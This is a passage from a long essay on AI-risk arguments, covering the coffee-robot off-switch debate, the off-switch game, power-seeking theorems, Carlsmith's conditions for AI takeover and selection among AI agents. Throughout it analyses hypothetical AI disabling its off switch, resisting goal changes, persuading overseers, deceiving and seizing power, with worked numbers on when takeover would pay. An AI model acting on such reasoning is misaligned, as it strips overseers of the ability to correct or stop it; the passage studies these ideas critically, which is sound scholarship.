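Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun what he thought of this. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has an interest in self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, and that you can turn it off then. He is right about a single cup, but an office robot with a standing order always has another cup to fetch, so his reply only covers tasks that end.

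He also wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and later compared such a machine to a car without brakes. A safeguard term is easy to add to the calculation. If the designers subtract a penalty of 0.10 for disabling the switch, disabling is worth 0.88 and the robot leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.08 has this effect. If the task is instead worth 100, perhaps because the robot has a hundred cups to bring, the two options are worth 98 and 90, so the penalty must exceed 8. A penalty of 0.10 would leave disabling far ahead, at 97.9 to 90. For a task of value *V*, the penalty must exceed *V*(*p* − *c*).

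LeCun could argue from this that one penalty term fixes the problem and that no hidden instinct works against it. Russell could reply that the right size of the penalty depends on the stakes, which may be much higher in use than the designers expected. The penalty also covers only the actions it specifies, so a robot that loses points for disabling its switch could still hide the switch or persuade the office manager not to use it.

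In the TIME interview, LeCun proposed hard-wired objectives, which are stricter than a penalty because they make it impossible for the system to produce an output that breaks its guardrails. Nobody would have to decide how large the penalty should be, but somebody would still have to define what counts as breaking a guardrail, which LeCun considers no harder than drafting laws. By 2025 his list of guardrails had grown. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* reports that he thinks two are essential, submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* also lists low-level rules, such as one against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He describes all of these as the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. So he does not think leaving out the urge to dominate is enough to make an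 AI safe, and he wants engineers to put other drives in.

He also replied in 2019 that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, much as education and laws shape people. He wrote that this should be easier with machines than with people, since engineers can modify a machine's objectives directly. That is a real advantage, but a robot that cares only about coffee would, like Bostrom's sand-counter, have a reason to block such a change, because the new version might fetch less coffee.

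In his other two replies, LeCun argued that a dangerous AI could be beaten, whatever its motives. Even the most intelligent machine is open to physical attack, he said, just as a virus can kill a person. He added that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win if the two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The claim that they always do is a strong one. Russell called the idea of protective robots terrifying, and Bengio took him to mean that they would be armed and could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with jurisdiction only over other AI systems.

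### Would killing be the best plan?

Zador disputed a different step, the claim that killing the human is the optimal solution. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, people may retaliate or may have built guard robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. Zador compared the murderous plan to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, a correct answer that hardly anybody would choose.

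The calculation supports his point about risk. If interfering with people carried a 15% chance of a response that stopped the robot, it would be worth 0.85, less than the 0.9 from accepting a 10% chance of shutdown. A weak AI surrounded by alert humans may therefore have good instrumental reasons to behave. Those reasons weaken as the AI becomes more capable or its overseers become less alert. Similarly, Cortés probably seized Moctezuma only when he had little left to lose.

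Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, as if one could deny that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador had given good reasons to doubt that an AI would kill people over coffee, but his force field would still leave people unable to control the AI.

LeCun then suggested that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired ones, and asked how else one could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans show no domination behaviour. A simpler explanation is that an orangutan that lives alone has little to gain from ruling others. Instrumental reasoning leads to power-seeking only where power is useful. Instrumental goals can also be strong in people. Most conquistadors wanted gold for what it would bring them in Spain, and they crossed an ocean and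 risked death to get it. The coffee robot has no separate urge to protect itself. Disabling the switch matters to it only because of the coffee, and is worth 8% of whatever the coffee is worth. Orangutans are poor evidence for LeCun's claim, though he may yet be right about the systems that companies build, if training gives them firm habits of obedience and only a slight tendency to scheme.

### Machines with the wrong objective

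The AI researcher Francesca Rossi thought it would be odd to build a robot capable of killing without also enabling it to understand that coffee is not worth a human life. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an online response to the debate, develops this into the best argument on LeCun's side. It distinguishes a machine built only to carry cups from a general servant that can act on any request. The cup-carrier is no more of a threat than other industrial machinery. The servant has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to prevent spills, and that it shouldn't go through Timbuktu. It would be strange if the servant understood all of this but not whether killing someone is acceptable. Some safeguards might therefore come with the ability to understand the request.

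Russell's answer to a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks applies here. A machine may understand that its plan will cause problems for people, but it won't take those problems into account if its objective leaves them out. Similarly, a swindler can understand what a victim wants without being moved to provide it. Whether a machine that understands people's wishes also acts on them depends on how developers train it to use that understanding, and the coffee example leaves out training.

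Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that do not share our values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, since engineers normally treat the objective as fixed and known. He gave the examples of social media companies, which chose software that maximised clicks, and fossil fuel companies, which maximise profit. Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people can handle misaligned values, which he considered reasonable to hope for but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that a greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous AI even if safe designs existed.

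LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since side effects emerge and people correct them. Both were partly right, because Facebook deployed a bad objective on an enormous scale and its engineers later replaced it. But software that ranks posts doesn't plan to prevent its own replacement, so we can't infer from this episode how correction would go with a system that did.

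Pinker and Russell had a similar exchange in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker said that nobody designs even a car solely to get from A to B as fast as possible, since cars also have brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. Russell replied that a thousand goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that designers will always leave something out of it. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He said that, under fairly general conditions, an optimiser pushes whatever its objective omits to extreme values because doing so helps it achieve what the objective includes.

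Pinker's other safeguard was to test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell thought such tests should happen but would give little confidence. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuitry. Tests of a powerful AI would have to cover its effects on the whole world as well as its internal workings.

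### A robot that is unsure about coffee

Russell doubted that longer lists of goals and prohibitions would solve the problem. In an earlier article for Scientific American, he proposed machines whose only purpose is to realise human values. They would start out uncertain about what those values are and learn about them by observing people's choices. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out how this design changes a robot's incentives.

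Their robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for her response, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If she switches it off at random, regardless of what the action is worth to her, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. The coffee calculation treats shutdown this way, because the 10% chance of it did not depend on whether fetching coffee was a good idea. Waiting can be the better choice if she uses the switch only when the action would be bad for her, because her decision is then evidence about what she wants.

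Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that coffee would do its owner good, worth 1, and a 40% chance that it would do her harm, worth −1, perhaps because her doctor has forbidden it. Fetching it without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.6, because she will accept the coffee if it is good for her and stop the robot if it is not. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even without a penalty for disabling it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

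People make mistakes, however. If the owner chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 − *e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that was certain the coffee was good for her would have a reason to disable the switch if she ever made mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is less than fully rational, the robot must be uncertain, or it will disable the switch. Sometimes a person should not have an off-switch, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. The same result is less welcome if a very capable AI comes to trust adults' judgement about as little as a toddler's.

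### Conflict without an urge to fight

In the podcast, Pinker rejected the idea that every intelligent or complex system must, by definition, preserve itself. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony. These examples show that self-preservation is not a universal law, but Russell's claim is narrower. It doesn't cover the phone, which does not choose between plans by predicting their results. The bee dies when that serves its colony, and an AI would have the same instrumental reason to accept destruction if that served its goal better than survival did.

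LeCun restated his case on Twitter some years after the coffee debate. He wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" because AI systems would resemble a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but don't want the job. The writer Karl von Wendt replied that this assumes people and their AI systems will not come into conflict. If their goals differ, each side's success can come at the other's expense, whether or not either enjoys winning. He doubted that anyone knows how to build the contented staff member LeCun describes, and he noted that dictators often start out in that position. An AI in conflict with people might also find it easiest to be useful and wait while they gave it more and more authority.

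Von Wendt exaggerates when he writes that any conflict of goals forces the parties into a contest without rules. People with different goals trade, compromise and obey courts every day, usually because fighting would leave them worse off. But as he points out, LeCun's comparison assumes that the assistant's other goals give it no reason to want the politician's office. If they did, the assistant's lack of ambition would not protect the politician.

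Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about evolution in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They imagine an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI will not drive the robot in front of a truck, because a wrecked robot can't fetch coffee. Humans have a survival instinct that helps keep them alive while they pursue other goals. An AI would protect itself by some other means, and would also acquire matter and energy, which are useful for almost every goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this behavior is dangerous whatever the reason for it.

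This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an AI without greed would have no reason to take things, but it is less convincing about how much an AI would take. Some useful steps, such as looking both ways before crossing a road, harm nobody, and a robot that needs one battery charge has little use for a power station. Even if something is useful for almost every goal, whether it is worth taking from people who object depends on the scale of the goal and on what else the AI cares about. An agent that wants power for its own sake has no natural stopping point, whereas one that wants power only to get coffee stops seeking it when more would no longer help, or when its designers make the drawbacks of seizing it outweigh the benefits.

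### What the coffee robot settled

The debate largely discredited the idea that a machine must have a drive to dominate before it can threaten human control. Russell said in 2020 that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who blamed such a drive. The coffee robot disables its off switch without one. AI may therefore have a substitute for the conqueror's drive, so pointing out that it lacks the drive does not refute the conquest analogy.

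The example doesn't show how often real systems would behave like the coffee robot. The robot computes the best plan for one fixed goal, knows about its off switch, can tamper with it and loses nothing by doing so. LeCun objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task with no way to deviate from it. That was a fair objection then, but developers have since built agents that plan and act over many steps, which answers much of it. Even so, nobody writes "coffee is worth 1" into a language model, and training need not produce anything that maximises a single quantity. Later theorems about which goals favour power address only part of this gap between the robot and real systems, because they concern the best plan for a goal, and a trained system may not follow the best plan.

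Russell himself did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make AI safe or strongly restrict its further development. His forecast relies on people noticing and acting on those warnings, much as LeCun's relies on engineers building in safeguards.

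## Why many different goals might all call for power, and how strong the argument is

The coffee robot shows that one goal can give a machine a reason to disable its off switch. Nobody knows what goals the most capable future AI systems will have, so a general case for worry cannot depend on knowing them. Two papers made that case in words, and later researchers tried to prove parts of it.

### From Omohundro to Bostrom

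In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning instrumental goals rather than instincts, and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist shutdown and try to break into other machines to copy itself.

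Bostrom's 2012 paper combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis matters because convergence would be fairly harmless if intelligence reliably brought good values. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the worry about AI seeking power also assumes developers will find it hard to be sure, before they release a system, that they have trained out an unwanted tendency. He is not certain that this assumption is true.

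Omohundro and Bostrom each listed instrumental goals but wrote little about power as such. Later writers used "power" as a common name for most of those goals.

### Three goals in four

The best-known attempt at a proof is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple illustration of the idea, an AI can press one button to shut itself down for good, or another to keep running and choose one of three final outcomes: a library, a garden or a factory. The AI cares only about the final outcome, and its goal ranks all four, including shutdown, without ties.

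If the AI's goal ranks shutdown highest, the AI should press the first button. Otherwise it should press the second and stay on. Someone who knows nothing about the goal has no reason to think any one of the four outcomes is more likely than another to rank highest, so they give each a one-in-four chance. Staying on is then the right choice for three goals in four. If staying on left a hundred outcomes open instead of three, it would be right for 100 goals in 101.

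Turner and colleagues start with any goal, written as a list of rewards for the outcomes, and count how many ways of reshuffling those rewards among the outcomes favour each choice. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of them, and the other 18 favour staying on. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the general result before criticising it. If one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of everything the other choice leads to, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way, then at least as many reshufflings favour the first choice as the second. This holds however much or little the agent cares about the distant future.

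Power here is a technical term for, roughly, the best result an agent could get from a position, averaged over the goals it might have and excluding any reward for the position itself. In the example, shutdown is worth 1.5 on average. Staying on is worth 3 in 18 of the 24 cases and 2 in the other six, an average of 2.75. The AI that stays on therefore has more power in this sense, although it has gained no money, weapons or influence over anyone.

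This result falls far short of showing that an AI would attempt conquest. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the best plans of an agent concerned with the far future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which people usually bring into the argument later, to explain why nobody could stop an AI that was already trying to take over. An AI that wants to stay on so that it can tend the garden has a reason to interfere with whoever controls the switch, but it may have no use for power over anyone else.

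### What training does to the count

The figure of three in four assumes complete ignorance about the goal, but developers do not pick goals at random. Suppose training makes shutdown nine times as likely to rank highest as each of the library, the garden and the factory. The weights are then 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the chance that staying on is the right choice falls from 75% to 3 in 12, or 25%. If shutdown is 97 times as likely, the chance is 3%. Training can also have the opposite effect. If a developer rewards an AI for finishing long tasks, shutdown may become only a tenth as likely as each of the others to rank highest, and staying on is then right about 97% of the time.

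Adding more outcomes to the list does not necessarily undo the effect of training. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her. Each extra crime adds more ways to reshuffle these values so that he would do something terrible, but it hardly makes him more likely to have grown up with such values. Likewise, if training gives a 90% chance that shutdown ranks highest, the other outcomes share the remaining 10%, however many there are.

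Carlsmith makes the same point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) with an example he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of arranging car parts do not produce a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't work. Similarly, arguments about what most goals have in common stop being relevant once somebody can select the goal carefully enough. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether AI developers can do this.

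The mistakes that training produces are not random either, so the theorem may not be a reliable guide to what happens when training misses its target. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Its mistaken goal was close to the intended one and easy to explain from its training. To know whether an AI with a slightly wrong goal would seek power, we have to look at the kinds of mistakes that training produces, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

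The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If shutdown in the example becomes five such states, there are eight possible outcomes, and five of them are harmless. By the same reasoning, for most goals the agent now does best by entering Dreamland. Either developers could remove much of the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

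Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. A defender of Turner and colleagues could add that only outcomes an agent distinguishes should count, and that the outside world has far more of those than Dreamland does. That seems right for many goals. But this defense requires knowing something about what the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require this.

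### Wanting money and robbing a bank

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad challenges the middle steps, which rely on instrumental convergence.

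He separates three claims, each stronger than the last:

- Power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

In a single sentence of his definition, Bostrom goes from what is useful to agents to what they will pursue. Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The step from pursuing power to disempowering humanity is larger still. Nearly everyone seeks some money, but few people would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks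 this is partly because most people would not enjoy ruling the world.

People usually defend the claim about disempowerment by saying that the AI will be misaligned and so won't have these scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost harmless. To endanger humanity as a whole, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so highly that the gains outweighed that harm. Known training failures don't show that AI will be misaligned to that degree. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Thorstad notes that many such examples come from very simple systems, and he expects language models to understand instructions and morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes.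 When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

Thorstad shows that the arguments have a gap, but he doesn't show that AI systems would stop short of takeover. His strongest claim is also stronger than a takeover would require, because it concerns a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step needs only some. Most sixteenth-century Spaniards never tried to conquer anything, but a few hundred were enough to start the fall of the Aztec empire. If developers run many powerful systems, it may matter little that most wouldn't try to take over, unless those systems or their users can restrain the rest. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI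 would be more than enough reason to worry.

The conquests also suggest a limit to the bank example. The tailors, merchants and carpenters who followed Pizarro presumably had scruples about robbing their neighbours in Spain. They had fewer when the prize was an empire, the victims were strangers and no court was nearby. People with several goals, some of them decent, can take part in a conquest if the decent goals don't extend to its victims. Scruples protect the bank because they apply to banks, and an AI's scruples would similarly have to apply to the situation in which it could take power.

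### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and tries to find out how much of it is true. His agent moves through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome, always taking the option with the highest expected value. He assumes only that no goal is impossible, that any goal is as likely as one that reshuffles the same values among the outcomes, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent's power as the range of prospects it could bring about, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the different outcomes.

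Tarsney proves that an agent with an unknown goal is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers every prospect the second does and some more. If the first position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do better at whatever it wanted, the probability is 1, and the agent would also accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get what would have happened if it had died. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Money, energy and computing power fit a little less well, because they help with every goal only under some idealisation.

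However, most choices involve a trade-off, and then there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a value of 0 and the rest 1. Ruling out the bad outcome guarantees it a value of 1, whereas favouring one of the good ones is worth only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest 0. Ruling out a bad outcome is then worth 1/3 and favouring the good one is worth 1/2, so this agent chooses to favour the good one. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which option an unknown agent is more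 likely to take. Tarsney concludes that no ranking of all possible options by power could always give the right prediction.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similarly mixed result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this gives an AI a reason to disempower humanity, since doing so could close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

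### Why near-absolute power is different

Tarsney makes an exception for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for it, whatever its goal, so the difficulty of ranking options no longer arises. Real agents will never have quite that much power, but they would find coming close to it almost as attractive.

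Even so, an agent might not seize absolute power. The easy-to-please agent can already guarantee itself a value of 1 by ruling out the one bad outcome, so absolute power would add nothing. The hard-to-please agent could use it to double its expected value, from 1/2 to 1. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would mean risking or giving up a great deal. In a world like today's, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. In such a world, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do.

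Tarsney's argument is strongest when one party has an overwhelming advantage, which is the case the conquest analogy concerns. Whether an AI could win affects whether it would try. Cortés had no overwhelming advantage in 1519. He was risking his life, and it took the hope of a fortune and the fear of a treason charge to make the risk worthwhile. An AI that was almost certain to win would need a much weaker reason to try, so its lack of a conqueror's ambition matters less as its advantage grows.

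An AI could also have near-absolute power without leaving people powerless. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. One party's power reduces another's when they want different things and won't give way. An AI could therefore gain enormous abilities without taking control from anyone if it wanted what people want, or if it wanted something else but deferred to them. Tarsney also notes that an agent might dislike the act of seizing power, apart from its consequences. None of his results depends on AI goals actually being random, and he leaves open the possibility that real systems will predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power or safe to trust with it.

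### When takeover would appeal to an AI

In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI may have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to, so he sets out what would have to be true for an attempt to gain power to make sense from the AI's point of view.

The AI would have to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and taking power would have to be among the options it considers. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no use for extra computers that would take an hour to hack. Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet many of these conditions, and that future agents will meet the rest, or come close, as companies try to build assistants that can run a business or carry out a research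 project. He is less confident about very long time horizons, because many useful tasks are short.

The rest depends on how the AI's best plan for taking power compares with its best plan that leaves people in charge. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how likely the theft is to succeed, how much she would value the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how content she is with her job.

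Made-up numbers show how these factors interact. Suppose that her job is worth 50 to her, a rich life on the run is worth 80, her dislike of stealing takes 10 off that, and failure is worth −100. At even odds, the theft is worth half of 70 minus half of 100, or −15, and she stays at her desk. If *p* is the chance of success, she steals when

70*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 50,

that is, when her chance of success is above about 88%. If a rise in salary makes the job worth 65, she needs odds of about 97%. If she dislikes stealing so much that it takes off 40 instead of 10, success is worth only 40 and she will not steal even if she is certain to get away with it.

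When an AI can take over the world very easily, failure is so unlikely that fear of it drops out of the same calculation. Scruples may also count for less, because an AI with many routes to power can look for one that its scruples don't cover, such as a form of deception that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. The AI then needs to prefer ruling the world only slightly to its best alternative. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. The story makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing else it wants by taking over. A person who wanted one paperclip but also wanted to spend the week with their family would not leave home for a month of hacking to make sure of the paperclip.

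Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on takeover being this easy. If the AI has a substantial chance of failing, or only a few routes to power, its other motives start to matter, and even imprecise training against lying or harming people might be enough to deter it. What it would win also matters. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want to rule the wasteland left after a nuclear attack on it.

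Cortés had a poor alternative to conquest, few scruples about the means and an enormous prize in view. An AI could match him on each of these points without craving status, so they test the conquest analogy better than asking whether an AI has the same drives as a conquistador. Developers can also change some of these conditions, which the Mexica could hardly do with Cortés. They can improve the AI's alternative to rebellion, train it to dislike the means rebellion would require, and make success less likely. Societies prevent crime in a similar way, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

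Carlsmith thinks the world may be able to avoid a single AI with an overwhelming advantage, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems holding it in check. Those systems might combine against people, or each might stop obeying people on its own. He expects that, by default, humanity will at some point depend on AI systems not choosing to seize power, on active efforts to stop them from doing so, or on both.

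### Does an AI have lasting goals at all?

Everything so far treats an AI as an agent that pursues goals over time, which several critics think is the main mistake. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures and the targets of digital systems, which are very different. The drives persist in every situation and belong to a self that wants to survive, while the targets are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context, with no self behind them. He writes that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

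Drexler adds that Bostrom's thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that many discussions drop this condition and apply the thesis to any sufficiently intelligent system. A language model can reason about a goal, or write a plan for achieving it, without pursuing it. Many AI applications also combine separate models that start up for one task and then stop, so there may be no lasting entity to have goals. Drexler proposes organising even superintelligent AI this way. Some models would draft plans, others would assess them, people would choose, and further models would carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources. He accepts that certain kinds of training, design or economic pressure could produce systems that pursue their own goals, but he regards this as a risk to manage, not a consequence of intelligence.

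Séb Krier, who works at Google, drew on Drexler's views to criticize *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which governments slow down AI development. Krier said the issue was whether AI's capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", not how capable AI would become. The group replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that people inside the leading AI companies also talk about models' motivations, because it helps them predict what models will do. It added that its scenario contains many AI systems with many different goals.

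Boudry objects that this second answer misreads the word "unitary". Krier was questioning whether any individual AI would have goals coherent enough for it to count as a single agent, not suggesting that there would be only one AI. Boudry is right about this, and a scenario with a thousand agents faces the same objection because it assumes that each one is coherent. The point about prediction is a better answer. If treating a system as though it has goals reliably predicts what it does, including how it gets around obstacles, then treating it that way may also predict that it will seek useful things like money and access, whether or not it has a self.

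In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares makes the related argument that the better a system is at long and difficult tasks, the more "wanting" it will show, in the behavioural sense used in their book. In the discussion, someone objected that a person can devise a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that the person still wants something, if only to solve the puzzle. This exchange supports Drexler on one point, that making a plan doesn't require wanting its result. But a company that uses an AI to run a project also needs it to carry out the plan.

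A system can do that without a persistent self. The East India Company pursued revenue in Bengal for decades, even though its directors, clerks and soldiers came and went and its London office disagreed with its officers in India. Its structure was rather like the one Drexler recommends, with plans, instructions, limited authority and reports to London. The Company's officers brought human ambitions with them, but Drexler expects his components to have none. Even so, the Company's division into parts did not by itself stop it from taking power.

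Boudry's idle language model is also becoming less typical. An agent with a standing task doesn't wait for a question, and its users may keep it running for as long as the task lasts. The danger Carlsmith describes depends on whether a goal lasts long enough for power to be worth having, which in turn depends on what people build. An AI whose goals disappeared after an hour would have little reason to plan a conquest, unless another part of the system preserved those goals. Drexler's proposal would keep most goals short-lived and leave the important choices to people. But work would stop whenever a person had to approve the next plan, and a company might be tempted to drop the approvals if a competitor already had.

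## Whether competition among AI systems could breed the drives that evolution gave humans

Instrumental convergence would give an AI substitutes for a conqueror's drives. According to another argument, AI could acquire the drives themselves, because AI systems compete to be used and copied much as animals compete to leave offspring. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would eventually rule the world and its inhabitants. If selection gave AI an urge to survive or dominate, the first difference that optimists cite between AI and human conquerors would disappear.

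In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry takes this possibility more seriously than instrumental convergence, although he doubts that current AI systems have lasting goals of their own. He calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and says it works in computers as well as in living things, but he denies that AI is going through it.

### Selection without genes

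Natural selection can happen without DNA. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires a population whose members differ, later members that resemble earlier ones, and differences that affect how many successors each kind leaves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets all three conditions, because companies will run many different agents, build new ones by adapting or imitating old ones, and keep those that work best. He gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now offers a browser based on the same underlying technology, so Chrome's design spread to its main rival without anything like biological reproduction.

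Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes over time and which contains no reference to genes. Let *z* be how much of the trait a system has, and *w* the number of successors it leaves, scaled so that the average is 1. Then

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The first term, a covariance, is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors, weighted by how many successors the system leaves. AI developers can make the second term large by retraining the next version, so training out a bad trait may cancel whatever selection has added.

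To illustrate selection with made-up numbers, suppose that 1% of the agents in use cut corners and nobody intervenes. In each round of replacement, companies make 5% more copies of each corner-cutter than of each honest agent. Corner-cutters would make up half the population after about 94 rounds, which would take 47 years if a round lasts six months and about four days if it lasts an hour. Hendrycks thinks AI systems designing their own successors could get through several generations in a few minutes.

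Hendrycks expects companies to favour AI agents that cut corners, even if they don't intend to. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options, so it tends to do better and other firms copy it. Companies are also less likely to switch off agents that their daily work relies on, so more of those agents survive. Others may spread by seeming more useful than they are, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build considerate systems, less considerate ones will outcompete them.

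He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense, and software that takes somebody's job often is too. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to establish but less alarming. Software can spread and displace workers because managers like it, without any tendency to resist the managers. Selection would bring back a conqueror's drives only if it favoured systems that hold on to power against the people who copy them.

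### Who decides which systems survive

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding satisfies them too, and it has produced many meek, obedient dogs because people kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that his claim that selection produces selfish creatures is true mainly of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

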